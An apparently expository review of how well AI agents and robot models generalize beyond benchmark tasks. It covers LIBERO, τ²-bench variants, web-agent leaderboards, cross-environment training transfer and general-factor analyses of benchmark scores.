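π0.5 leads the reasoning model by more than 20 points when the practised movement still works, but the reasoning model leads when the robot has to do something else, by almost 57 points on new tasks. In those trials, π0.5 tended to carry out the task it had practised in that scene, regardless of the instruction. A buyer who chose by LIBERO score would have picked the weaker system for new tasks.

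Which system is better overall depends on how often new tasks come up. Suppose a share m of a robot's jobs are new tasks in familiar scenes, and the rest are LIBERO's own. The two systems do equally well when

0.969(1 − m) + 0.0075m = 0.744(1 − m) + 0.574m,

which gives m of about 0.28. If more than 28% of the jobs are new, the reasoning model completes more of them. For a robot that repeats the same 40 jobs all day, π0.5 is clearly the better choice.

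Tang and colleagues took their figures for π0.5 from three earlier reports rather than running it themselves, and other measurements differ. The 0.75% is an average of rounded figures for the four suites, while Zhou and colleagues' results for single tasks give about 1.1%. Wu and colleagues got a much higher figure for π0.5 on new tasks, 24.8%. The reason is unclear, but the teams may have used different versions of the test or differently trained copies of the model. Using Wu and colleagues' figure reduces the reasoning model's lead on new tasks to about 33 points and raises the break-even share of new tasks from 28% to 41%, but the order stays the same. The reports agree fairly well on moved objects, where π0.5 scores 20.8%, 25.7% and 26.8%.

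The experiment gives less evidence about why the two systems differ, because they have different base models, training methods and ways of controlling the arm. Tang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 copies movements, while their model keeps the base model's ability to read an instruction and learns to act on it. Reasoning matters to their model, whose success rate on LIBERO falls to 21.9% when it reasons only briefly before each move. But they did not repeat the new tasks with brief reasoning or train π0.5 by reinforcement learning, either of which would help separate the causes.

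General-purpose models from OpenAI have a similar profile. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol the same cameras and controls. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra completed 80.6% of LIBERO attempts and Sol 76.2%. At medium effort, both fell to just under 50%. Astra's score at maximum effort is 16 points below π0.5's and would place Astra, one of the most capable models available, behind 18 of the 21 VLAs on the 2025 list.

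### How far practice on 40 tasks carried over

The reasoning model's training was as narrow as π0.5's, since it practised on the same 40 tasks, yet it improved on tasks well outside LIBERO. The table compares the base model with the LIBERO-trained model on tests that were not part of that training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO's Long suite, after training on the other three suites | 0.4% | 39.0% |
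| Picking up objects with a two-armed robot in another simulator | 10.7% | 39.9% |
| Aligning blocks with the same two-armed robot | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| RoboLab-120, a third simulator with 120 tasks | 5.4% | 22.1% |
| Picking up objects and aligning blocks with a real two-armed robot | 0% | 23% |

The gains are largest where the new task resembles the old ones. LIBERO's tasks mostly involve picking things up, and success at that nearly quadrupled in the second simulator. Aligning blocks instead requires pushing them with a set square. Success at that rose four points, which could easily be chance because each figure is based on at most 200 attempts. On RoboLab-120, success rose from 5.2% to 28.6% on simple tasks but only from 1.2% to 3.5% on complex ones.

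Tang and colleagues ran 30 trials on a real robot with each of three models. In 20 trials, the robot had to lift one of ten everyday objects, such as a stapler or a rope, by 10 centimetres. In the other ten, it had to push three blocks into a straight row. The base model failed every trial. The model trained only on LIBERO succeeded in seven, six of them lifts. The third model, which was also trained on these two tasks in simulation with a different robot, succeeded in 18 (60%).

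The 60% therefore measures how well performance on practised tasks transfers to a real, unfamiliar robot. The 23% is better evidence about new tasks, because that model had practised neither task. Both figures come from small samples, and treating the trials as independent gives 95% intervals of roughly 42% to 75% for the final model and 12% to 41% for the LIBERO-only model. No model lifted the brush or the air pump, which fell over in all six attempts.

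Tang and colleagues also describe two tasks unlike anything in the training. The final model drew a simple line version of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* on a whiteboard, and it chose the right chemical to test whether a solution was alkaline. Both tasks required a prompt that described the robot and the job in detail. These are single demonstrations with no success rate, so they show that the model can do such tasks but not how reliably.

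The final model did worse on a broader test. Tang and colleagues ran it on all 42 tasks of RoboDojo, the second simulator's benchmark, and it succeeded in 21 of 540 attempts. Fifteen of those successes were on the two tasks it had practised, and the other six were on just two more, so its success rate outside the practised tasks was about 1%. The failures would matter to a buyer whatever their cause, but lack of skill is only part of the reason for them, because in 370 attempts the model reached the limit on how much text and how many images it can hold at once.

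VLAs can do some new tasks. Another version of π0.5, trained on DROID, a large collection of recordings from real robots, completed 28.0% of attempts on RoboLab-120. The final reasoning model completed 37.3%, and the best VLA-like system in the comparison completed 36.8%. On the benchmark's complex tasks, the VLA-like system completed 25.3% and the reasoning model 13.2%. Training on 40 fixed tasks probably contributed at least as much as the design of VLAs to π0.5's near-total failure on LIBERO-PRO's new tasks.

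### Where GPT-6 Astra still fails

A general-purpose agent that has never practised LIBERO's movements needs a different test, one that separates working out what to do from being able to do it. *LIBERO-Agent* (Diao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from LIBERO and related benchmarks. Its main set has 30 tasks in three groups of ten. In the first group, the hard part is identifying the right object, such as the heaviest of several identical-looking mugs. In the second, the target is obvious and the hard part is a single action. The third group has long tasks with several stages. An agent gets three attempts at each task and is credited only with what it achieves in all three.

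Most of the seven agents could identify the right object but could do little with it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash picked the correct target in 90% of the tasks in the first group but completed none of them. GPT-6 Astra did far better than the rest, completing every task in the first group and all the easy single actions, including pouring and opening a drawer. Of five harder actions, such as inserting a tube, wiping up a spill and opening a microwave, it was fully reliable on only two, and none of the other six agents was reliable on any.

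On the long tasks, Astra reliably completed 50% of the stages in the easy half and 22% in the hard half. Diao and colleagues examined its attempts at the five hard tasks stage by stage. Of the 60 stages in those attempts, Astra reached 39 and completed 22, failing at the other 17 it reached. It was unable to carry out the physical operation itself in only four of these. In nine, one stage interfered with another. For example, Astra put an object where it blocked something needed later, or knocked over something already in place. Other failures came from wrong geometry, such as trying to insert a tube that was facing the wrong way.

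Astra's single movements were often excellent. Excluding failures caused by interference, it succeeded at 94% of the stages that required working a mechanism such as a latch or a door, while the three next-best agents succeeded at between 7% and 38%. This seems to be partly because Astra kept hold of handles. Across 64 attempts by these agents to open something, none of the 19 without sustained contact succeeded, and all 11 with the most contact did.

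Astra's remaining weakness is therefore mostly in looking ahead, which short tasks hardly test. A video of someone else's successful attempt raised its stage completion on the long tasks from 36% to 66%, perhaps because the video showed a workable order of steps, but it still reached only 39% on the hard half. Tang and colleagues measured Astra at 77.4% on LIBERO's own Long suite, where most tasks join two simple jobs. That figure comes from different controls, effort settings and scoring rules, so it can't be compared precisely with the earlier ones. Still, an agent that is good at putting two things in a basket can evidently struggle when the first object it puts down gets in the way of the second.

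## Experiments that give software agents new kinds of task

Testing a software agent on a new task often takes only a new request and a few database records, whereas testing a robot may take new objects or a new simulator. Researchers can therefore test software agents on tasks outside a benchmark's list with fairly little work. Some keep the agent's environment and write a wider range of tasks. Others train an agent in one environment, such as a simulated house, and test it in a very different one, such as an online shop.

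### Fifty airline tasks, 30 tool sequences

In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues widened the range of tasks in τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The agent works for an airline, a shop or a phone company, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent is given a written policy to follow and a set of tools, which are functions for actions such as looking up or cancelling a reservation. It succeeds if the company's database ends up in the right state.

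Each task comes with a reference solution, a list of tool calls that produces the right result. Keren and colleagues use these lists to measure how varied a benchmark's tasks are. They keep only the names of the tools, in order, so two requests to cancel a flight count as the same however the customers word them. A tool sequence is a reasonable though imperfect stand-in for a task type because it shows what the agent has to do. By this measure, the airline part of τ²-bench is narrow, with only 30 different tool sequences across its 50 tasks and an average of fewer than three calls per solution.

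One measure of coverage is edit distance, the lowest total weight of the edits that turn one sequence of tools into another. Adding or removing a tool counts as 1. Replacing a tool counts as 0.33 if the new one does a similar job, such as searching for one-stop flights instead of direct ones. It counts as 0.66 if the jobs differ but both tools only read the database or both change it, and 1 otherwise. The other main measure is the share of runs of two to six consecutive tools that are distinct.

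Suppose a benchmark has three tasks. In task A, the agent looks up a reservation and cancels it. In task B, it looks up a reservation, searches for direct flights and changes the booking. Turning A into B requires adding a search (1) and replacing the cancellation with a change (0.66), so the distance between them is 1.66. The benchmark's coverage then depends on task C.

| Task C | Distance from A | Distance from B | Average distance | Distinct pairs of tools |
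|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task B again, for another customer | 1.66 | 0 | 1.11 | 3 of 5 |
| Task B with a one-stop flight | 1.66 | 0.33 | 1.22 | 5 of 5 |
| Look up a customer and send a voucher | 0.99 | 1.99 | 1.55 | 4 of 4 |

Searching for a one-stop flight instead of a direct one is hardly a new kind of task. The average edit distance rises only slightly, from 1.11 to 1.22, while the share of distinct pairs rises from 60% to 100%, and neither measure is enough on its own.

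### Building tasks from tool sequences

Keren and colleagues start with a sequence of tools and then invent a customer who would need it, whereas benchmark designers usually write a scenario first and then work out which tools it needs.

Most random sequences make no sense, because, for example, an agent can't change a reservation that it has just cancelled. Keren and colleagues therefore built a simple statistical model that chooses each tool according to the two before it. The model keeps separate counts for sequences that a language model has judged plausible and implausible, and it favours tools with a high ratio of

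share among plausible sequences / share among implausible sequences.

If a flight search follows a certain pair of tools in 20% of plausible cases and 5% of implausible ones, the ratio is 4, so the model will often choose a search at that point. The language model judges whether each new sequence is plausible, and its judgment updates the counts. After 3,000 attempts, 86.7% of the sequences passed as plausible, compared with 6.7% of sequences with randomly chosen tools.

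Keren and colleagues then drew 2,000 sequences, grouped similar ones by edit distance and kept the most central sequence in each group. This left 50 sequences for the airline and 114 each for the shop and the phone company, the same numbers as the tasks in τ²-bench. For each sequence, a language model wrote a customer, a request and the necessary database records. Another agent then tried to solve the task using the reference solution's tool calls, given in scrambled order and with some details hidden. If it failed, the task had to be repaired or replaced. The set cost $725 to generate.

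| | Airline | Shop | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct tool sequences | 30 → 50 | 75 → 114 | 94 → 114 |
| Average number of tool calls | 2.8 → 11.4 | 4.8 → 10.7 | 4.5 → 6.5 |
| Average edit distance | 3.8 → 8.4 | 4.9 → 7.1 | 4.3 → 5.5 |
| Share of distinct runs | 37% → 78% | 39% → 65% | 38% → 71% |

Some of the increase in edit distance comes from length, since two long sequences have more places to differ. The airline solutions became four times as long, while the distance between them slightly more than doubled. The share of distinct runs is better evidence of variety, because longer sequences give tools more chances to repeat. Keren and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Luna to write 100 airline sequences directly and compared them with 100 of their own sequences of the same lengths. Only 49% of the runs in GPT-6 Luna's sequences were distinct, compared with 84% in theirs, but the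 average edit distances were close, at 3.34 and 3.51.

The new tasks still use the old tools, and many combine familiar requests. In one, an airline customer moves a delayed flight, asks which airports the airline serves, adds two bags to another booking, asks about direct flights and claims compensation. An agent that can handle each request separately doesn't have to learn a new tool, but it does have to keep track of more in one conversation.

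### Scores fell, but the tasks were also harder

The paper's summary reports that Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, fell from between 0.82 and 0.94 on τ²-bench to between 0.28 and 0.61 on the new tasks. The 0.28 counts only the airline tasks that the model solved in all three attempts, so it is not comparable with the other figures. The equivalent figure on the original airline tasks was 0.68. On single attempts, with GPT-5.2 playing the customer, Gemini-3-Flash fell from 82% to 56% for the airline, from 87% to 55% for the shop and from 94% to 61% for the phone company.

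With Gemini-3-Flash playing the customer, the order of two agents also changed.

| Agent | Airline | Shop | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72% → 34% | 88% → 44% | 90% → 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 64% | 67% → 54% | 81% → 72% |

Gemini-3-Flash tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the original airline tasks and beat it in the other two domains, but it trailed in all three on the new tasks. Keren and colleagues made 33 comparisons between original and new tasks across all the agents and simulated customers. Success was lower on the new tasks in 31 of them, the same in one and higher in one.

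Keren and colleagues suggest that high scores on existing benchmarks often reflect saturation more than robust ability. But the last step in making the new tasks was to make them harder, so failures on them don't by themselves show that agents had mastered only a narrow set of tool sequences. In the plain version of the airline task described above, the customer gives both reservation numbers and asks for the $50 voucher they are owed. In the harder version, the customer withholds the numbers, tries to pay with a card that isn't on file, claims a higher membership level and demands $150. Other tasks gained decoys, such as a flight on the right route with no free seats.

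Hardening a task doesn't change its tool sequence, so any difference in success between the plain and hardened versions comes from difficulty. When Keren and colleagues compared the two versions on airline and shop tasks, two agents' success rates were 36% to 55% lower on the hardened ones. Gemini-3-Flash's total fall, with the same simulated customer, was 53% for the airline and 50% for the shop, so hardening could account for most or all of it. Length probably contributed too, since success was 13 to 20 percentage points lower on tasks with long solutions than on tasks with short ones.

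A smaller experiment comes closer to separating breadth from difficulty. Keren and colleagues applied their method to AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write Python code to operate apps, and reported results for the plain and hardened versions separately.

| Agent | 24 original tasks | 50 new tasks, plain | 50 new tasks, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 86% | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.0% | 84% | 50% |
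| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.2% | 84% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 41.7% | 84% | 54% |

Three of the four agents did better on the plain new tasks than on the original ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well. All four then lost at least 24 points when the tasks became harder. These results suggest that the new sequences alone did not hurt performance, but the comparison is rough. Each agent attempted the 24 original tasks only once, which gives margins of error of about 13 to 20 points. The method is also designed to make its plain tasks unambiguous, and unusually clear instructions could offset any difficulty from unfamiliar sequences.

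None of these results shows that a wider range of tool sequences alone lowers an agent's score. Testing this would require old and new tool sequences, each in plain and hardened versions, with solutions of similar length. The missing set is the old tasks, hardened in the same way as the new ones. If agents did just as badly on those, their low scores would be due to awkward customers and long conversations rather than the wider range of tool sequences.

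The drop in scores matters to a company that wants to use such an agent, whatever the cause. With the same tools and policy, Gemini-3-Flash solved 90% of the original phone-company tasks but 55% of the new ones. Like the simulated customers, real ones forget their reservation numbers and ask for more than they are entitled to, though probably less persistently.

### More websites, and a year of progress

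Web agents have been through a similar retest. WebArena uses working copies of a few websites, whereas Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, covering shopping, finance, travel and government services. The 2025 paper that introduced Online-Mind2Web, *An Illusion of Progress?*, questioned whether web agents had improved as much as earlier results suggested.

The early scores were low. Steel.dev, a browser software vendor, lists two agents' success rates by task difficulty on its results page, *Online-Mind2Web*.

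| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E, with GPT-4o | 49.4% | 26.6% | 6.8% | 28.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 56.6% | 20.3% | 14.9% | 29.0% |

Both agents completed about half of the easy tasks, so they could sometimes handle unfamiliar live sites. Much of the shortfall came from tasks rated medium or hard in the benchmark. As with the customer-service tasks, a low score on a broader test is not enough to determine how much of the drop is due to breadth.

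These figures are now out of date. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page for the scaffold *SeeAct* lists GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 42.3%. By April 2026, the best score on Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* was 97.0%, for Browser Use Cloud. The same site lists GPT-5.4 at 93.0%.

Part of that rise may come from a change in who judges whether an agent succeeded. Steel.dev warns that people, the automatic judge WebJudge and developers' own judging agents can give the same agent different scores. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard could have provided a steadier comparison, but Princeton has paused adding new models, according to the leaderboard's *Online Mind2Web* page. Still, more generous judging is unlikely to account for a rise from under 30% to over 90%. Agents have evidently become far better at errands on a wide range of websites, so the low scores of 2025 don't reflect what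 they can do in late 2026.

More websites do not necessarily mean more kinds of task. Steel.dev quotes three examples from the benchmark, and in all three the agent has to find something: a page about submitting music releases, reviews of a beef sirloin recipe, and full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. Three tasks out of 300 are weak evidence about the rest, but an evaluator who wants to know how varied the goals are would have to count the goals separately from the websites.

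### Practice in one environment, tests in three others

When an agent's benchmark score rises through training, the agent may have become more capable in general or only better at that benchmark. Training it in one environment and testing it in others helps distinguish the two possibilities.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave new kinds of task to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in four text environments. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores. In WebShop, it must find and buy a product that matches a description. In the puzzle Sokoban, it must push a box to a target without getting the box stuck. In SciWorld, it works in a simulated science laboratory.

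The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so it had no ability there that training could damage. Liu and colleagues therefore first trained it to imitate expert demonstrations from SciWorld and some of its own attempts from ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained copies of the resulting model by reinforcement learning, each in one environment, and tested every copy in all four.

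| Training after the warm-up | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Every copy improved by 20 to 61 points in the environment where it practised and got worse in the other three, though some of the twelve losses were small.

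ALFWorld is the clearest case. Success there nearly quadrupled, while the average across the other three environments fell from 23.5% to 16.8%. Suppose a share m of an agent's work lies outside ALFWorld and resembles an even mix of the other three. Training then changes its overall success rate by

60.6(1 − m) − 6.7m

percentage points. The result is positive as long as m is below about 0.90. If 95% of the work lies outside ALFWorld, the agent becomes about three points worse overall, although its benchmark score has risen by more than 60.

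### What helped or hurt transfer

Liu and colleagues looked for features of an environment that limit these losses. Training in SciWorld or Sokoban did less damage than training in WebShop or ALFWorld. They link this to how much text the agent must read at each step and how much planning the tasks require. Descriptions average about 1,600 characters in ALFWorld and between 2,900 and 3,100 in the other three. With only four environments, many other differences could explain the ranking. Task similarity was a poor guide to how well training carried over. SciWorld's tasks are much like ALFWorld's, yet the model trained on Sokoban did slightly better in SciWorld than the one trained on ALFWorld.

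For a more direct test of the idea about reading, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is blue, to half of the training attempts. The goals and available actions stayed the same. After WebShop training with these distractions, the model completed 25.8% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 17.0% after ordinary WebShop training and 21.9% before any WebShop training. The distractions raised total success outside the training environment in all six comparisons, although success in Sokoban fell in two of them. Agents that have to pick out relevant details from cluttered text during training may rely less on the exact format of the training environment.

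Written reasoning made a larger difference in some cases. Liu and colleagues also started with a model that had no warm-up and only brief practice in WebShop, and trained it on ALFWorld with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Before ALFWorld training | 25.8% | 34.4% |
| After training with reasoning | 73.0% | 15.2% |
| After training without reasoning | 77.0% | 0.8% |

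A developer who compared the two trained models on ALFWorld alone would slightly prefer the one that performs very poorly on shopping tasks. Liu and colleagues also tested the model trained without reasoning without letting it reason, and they give no score for an untrained model under that condition. Some of the gap may therefore come from how they tested the model rather than from what it learned.

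The warm-up reduced later losses in the environments it included. When the model then trained on ALFWorld, its success rate in WebShop fell by 8 points with the warm-up and by 19 without it. The effect was reversed in Sokoban, which the warm-up did not include. ALFWorld training lowered the Sokoban success rate from 14.1% to 9.8% with the warm-up, but raised it from 12.5% to 14.0% without it.

In this study, the model had already practised on WebShop before it trained on ALFWorld, so its WebShop score partly measured how well it remembered that practice. An evaluator therefore needs to know an agent's whole training history before calling an environment new.

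### New rooms and new task types

In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld. It completed 66.7% of ALFWorld tasks in rooms it had not seen, but 5.7% of tasks in WebShop.

Training on household chores barely changed the model's success rate on WebShop, which was only 5.2% beforehand. But its partial-credit score fell from 23.1 to 13.2 out of 100, so its wrong purchases seem to have matched the requests less closely. The before and after figures come from separate experiments in the same paper, and small differences in set-up could affect the comparison. The model was capable of learning to shop, since it reached 60.6% when Lu and colleagues trained it on WebShop itself.

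ALFWorld's unseen rooms are a much easier test of transfer than new kinds of task, because the agent has already practised all six task types. *SEED* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless presents results from these rooms as "cross-domain generalization". A 3-billion-parameter model trained with a standard method scored 75.0% on the ordinary test and 70.9% in unseen rooms, a drop of only four points. The paper's own training method raised these scores to 91.8% and 86.2%, again with a small drop of 5.6 points.

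A developer could test an agent on a new kind of task within ALFWorld by leaving one of the benchmark's six task types out of training. Leaving out only the cooling tasks would be a mild test, because an agent that has learned to heat things in the microwave might manage to cool them by using the fridge in the same way. Leaving out heating, cooling and cleaning together would be stricter, since the agent would have to discover that an object sometimes needs treatment before it goes to its destination.

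Lu and colleagues also improved transfer by training the model to predict what it would observe after each action, as well as to choose actions that earned rewards. After this training on ALFWorld, success rose to 76.3% in unseen rooms but only 10.8% in WebShop, where the partial-credit score rose to 44.8. The model still did about twice as well in WebShop as it had before any training.

### From puzzle games to chores and shopping

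In *CAST*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on one of three puzzle games, Sokoban, Minesweeper or Rush Hour, and then tested it on ALFWorld and WebShop. They ran the untrained model on the same tests as a baseline.

Four existing reinforcement-learning methods raised average success on the games from 16.6% to between 42% and 45%. Average success outside the games changed little. The untrained model completed 30.2% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with averages of 27% to 32% for the trained models, and 18.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 17% to 18%. Individual results varied more. Two models trained on Rush Hour by different methods scored 18.6% and 40.0% in ALFWorld, so a result from one game and one method is weak evidence about transfer.

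Wang and colleagues' own method did better. The existing methods mainly reward a model for winning, which makes it hard to learn which moves helped. Their method also uses a program that can solve the game from any position. If N is the smallest number of moves still needed, the model earns credit for each move equal to

N before the move − N after the move.

A move that leaves the puzzle 11 moves from solved instead of 12 scores 1, a wasted move scores 0, and a move that makes the puzzle unsolvable scores −12. Training with this extra signal raised average success to 62.1% on the games, 37.9% in ALFWorld and 22.7% in WebShop. Wang and colleagues didn't establish why the benefit carried over. The model may have learned to think ahead, or it may have learned more from each game.

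WebShop appears in all three of these training studies, which makes it possible to set their results side by side.

| Model and practised task | Success on practised task | Success in WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, ALFWorld, no warm-up | 25.8% → 73.0% | 34.4% → 15.2% |
| Llama 8B, ALFWorld, with warm-up | 21.9% → 82.5% | 38.3% → 30.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B, ALFWorld | 4.1% → 70.0% | 5.2% → 5.7% |
| Qwen 4B, Sokoban, standard method (GRPO) | 44.3% → 71.3% | 18.8% → 20.4% |
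| Qwen 4B, Sokoban, credit for each move | 44.3% → 77.0% | 18.8% → 23.2% |

Success on the practised task rose by at least 27 points every time, while the change in WebShop ranged from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 4. Even a very large rise in a benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of improvement elsewhere if it comes from training on that benchmark. The size of a loss also depends on where the model started. The Llama model without the warm-up had recently learned to shop, so its WebShop score had room to fall, whereas the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's score was already too low to drop much further.

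These are all small research models that trained intensively on one environment at a time. A frontier model starts with far more knowledge, and its developers can train it on many environments together, which should make it less likely to forget one while learning another. The protective effect of Liu and colleagues' warm-up is some evidence for this, as is the 27-billion-parameter model's improvement in two other simulators after it practised only on LIBERO's robot tasks.

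## Correlations across benchmarks and the case for a general ability

Training small models intensively on one kind of task did little to improve their performance on other kinds, and often harmed it. But developers train large models on a great variety of material, and large models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even ones that look quite different. This correlation is the strongest argument for drawing a broad conclusion from a narrow test. If most scores depend on a shared ability, any few tasks that require it can measure it, and the kinds of task missing from a benchmark matter much less than an audit suggests.

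### Spearman's g

Human test scores show a similar correlation. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlated positively, and psychologists now call this pattern a positive manifold. Spearman explained it by a single "general intelligence", or g.

A positive correlation between two benchmarks means that models that score above average on one usually score above average on the other. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, and equals 1 when both benchmarks give the same order. If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.79 means that two randomly chosen models rank in the same order on both benchmarks about 80% of the time.

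To summarize many correlations at once, researchers often use principal components. They rescale each of K benchmarks so that its scores have a variance of 1, which makes the total variance K. They then look for the weighted sum of the K scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance divided by K is its share of the total. If every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the weights are equal and the share is

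[1 + (K − 1)r] / K.

With 12 benchmarks and an r of 0.79, the share is 81%. If r were 0, it would be only 1/12, or 8%.

Factor analysis is a related method that separates what benchmarks have in common from what is specific to each. When there is only one factor, a benchmark's loading is its correlation with that factor. A loading of 0.9 means that the factor accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variance in that benchmark's scores. If two benchmarks have only this factor in common, their correlation is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72.

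*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that in people, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance. Psychologists still disagree about whether a single mental capacity causes this statistical regularity. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson offered an explanation that doesn't require one. In a simple version, the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Two tests then share about 25 abilities, so their scores correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5.

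Positive correlations among existing tests fit both explanations, but the two imply different results on new kinds of task. If a single capacity underlies all the scores, a good score should carry over to any task that requires thought. It should carry over less widely if the tests merely require some of the same abilities, because then it depends on how far the new task draws on abilities that the old tests used.

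### How closely AI benchmarks agree

The pattern is often stronger in AI models than in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten common benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different categories.

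*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also found a single factor that explained most of the variation across agent benchmarks, after running eight models, each in two scaffolds, on 54 of them. Three well-chosen tasks from a benchmark reproduced its ranking of the 16 systems with an average correlation of 0.92. For CyberGym, a security benchmark with more varied types of task, the correlation was 0.75. Specialized benchmarks of financial and laboratory work were also hard to predict from the others.

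These eight models range from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and models that differ so much in ability are easy to rank. The earlier analysis of 54 models on nine agent benchmarks found that models' advantages on particular benchmarks were almost as large as the differences between models that held across benchmarks.

The method does not always produce a dominant factor. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that one factor explained only 47% of the variance, while three explained 77%. Several tests of whether models refuse harmful requests fell at the opposite end of one factor from a test of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. A model that refuses readily does well on the first kind of test and badly on the second.

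### One leaderboard and two answers

Whether a general factor makes other measurements unnecessary is a separate question, which *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined for four benchmarks of paid work and tool use. These benchmarks, which the paper calls economic, are GDPval, a command-line benchmark and two customer-service benchmarks. The data come from a public leaderboard that also has eight tests of knowledge, scientific coding, following instructions and similar skills. Of the leaderboard's 548 model configurations, 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance.

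Zhu set the hypotheses before analysing the data and applied two tests. The first, a structural test, was whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. Zhu removed each benchmark's trend over time, since newer models tend to score higher on everything, and counted the factors that were larger than random data of the same size would produce. There was only one, so there was no separate economic factor.

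The predictive test hid one economic benchmark at a time and estimated its scores from the other 11. A simple average of the 11 explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and a three-factor summary explained 81%. The three factors lowered the average squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. By this test, a single general score leaves out some information that helps predict scores. The three-factor advantage held for linear methods, which predicted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees.

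The tests give different answers because one needs a larger effect than the other. With 96 configurations, a second component needed a variance of about 1.57 to stand out from chance, but it had 0.91. A small but consistent gain in prediction is much easier to detect. Three factors improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks by slightly more on average, so the extra information was not specifically economic.

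The 77% is the more useful result for someone who has only a narrow test, and it is encouraging. But the 11 benchmarks always included the other three economic ones. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four together would be a sharper test, but did not run it. The models' release dates and scale alone explained 46%.

### Newer, larger and related models

A model from 2026 will beat one from 2023 at almost anything, so a sample that spans several years produces high correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI warns of this in its own figures. A buyer choosing between two models from the same month needs to know whether scores still correlate among models of the same age.

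Benchmark scores still correlate after the time trend is removed, though less strongly. Krakauer analysed 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance before the time trend was removed and 77% after. In Zhu's data, the same adjustment lowered the first factor's portion of the shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The interval for that change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so its size is very uncertain.

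Krakauer also used four of the benchmarks to compare periods. The first component's share was 92% for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for seven models from the following six months, and 64% for four later models, when reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 were appearing. Krakauer suggests that a second ability was emerging, which separates long chains of reasoning from broad recall.

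That would weaken the case for a single ability, but the last figure is very weak evidence. With only four models, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance on average even if their scores on different benchmarks were unrelated. Correlations also fall when models bunch together near the top of a benchmark. When Krakauer pooled all the periods, the first component's share stayed above 90%.

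Model size has a similar effect to age. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning questions. Removing the effect of model size lowered the average rank correlation between sets from 0.64 to 0.48. If scores are normally distributed, this means two models rank in the same order on two sets about 67% of the time instead of 73%. Before this adjustment, the correlation was 0.93 between two similar sets about lists of objects, but 0.11 between questions about sports and puzzles about who is lying.

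Kearns found one factor that explains 72% of the shared variance and considers it largely a stand-in for size. But if larger models do better at nearly everything, size may be a cause of general ability, and subtracting its effect subtracts part of the ability too. The full correlation can help predict how a much larger model will do on an untested task, but the lower correlation that remains after subtracting the effect of size is more relevant for choosing between two models of equal size.

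*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six explanations of the scores of over 4,000 models on six benchmarks from the leaderboard that Kearns used. The misfit column shows how badly each explanation reproduces the correlations between questions, where 0 is a perfect fit. The last column shows how often each explanation rates a correct answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one, tested on answers not used to fit it. Guessing would score 0.5.

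| Explanation | What lies behind the scores | Misfit | Unseen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One factor | A single general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchy | A general ability that acts through one ability per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | Separate but related abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | A general ability plus an unrelated one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
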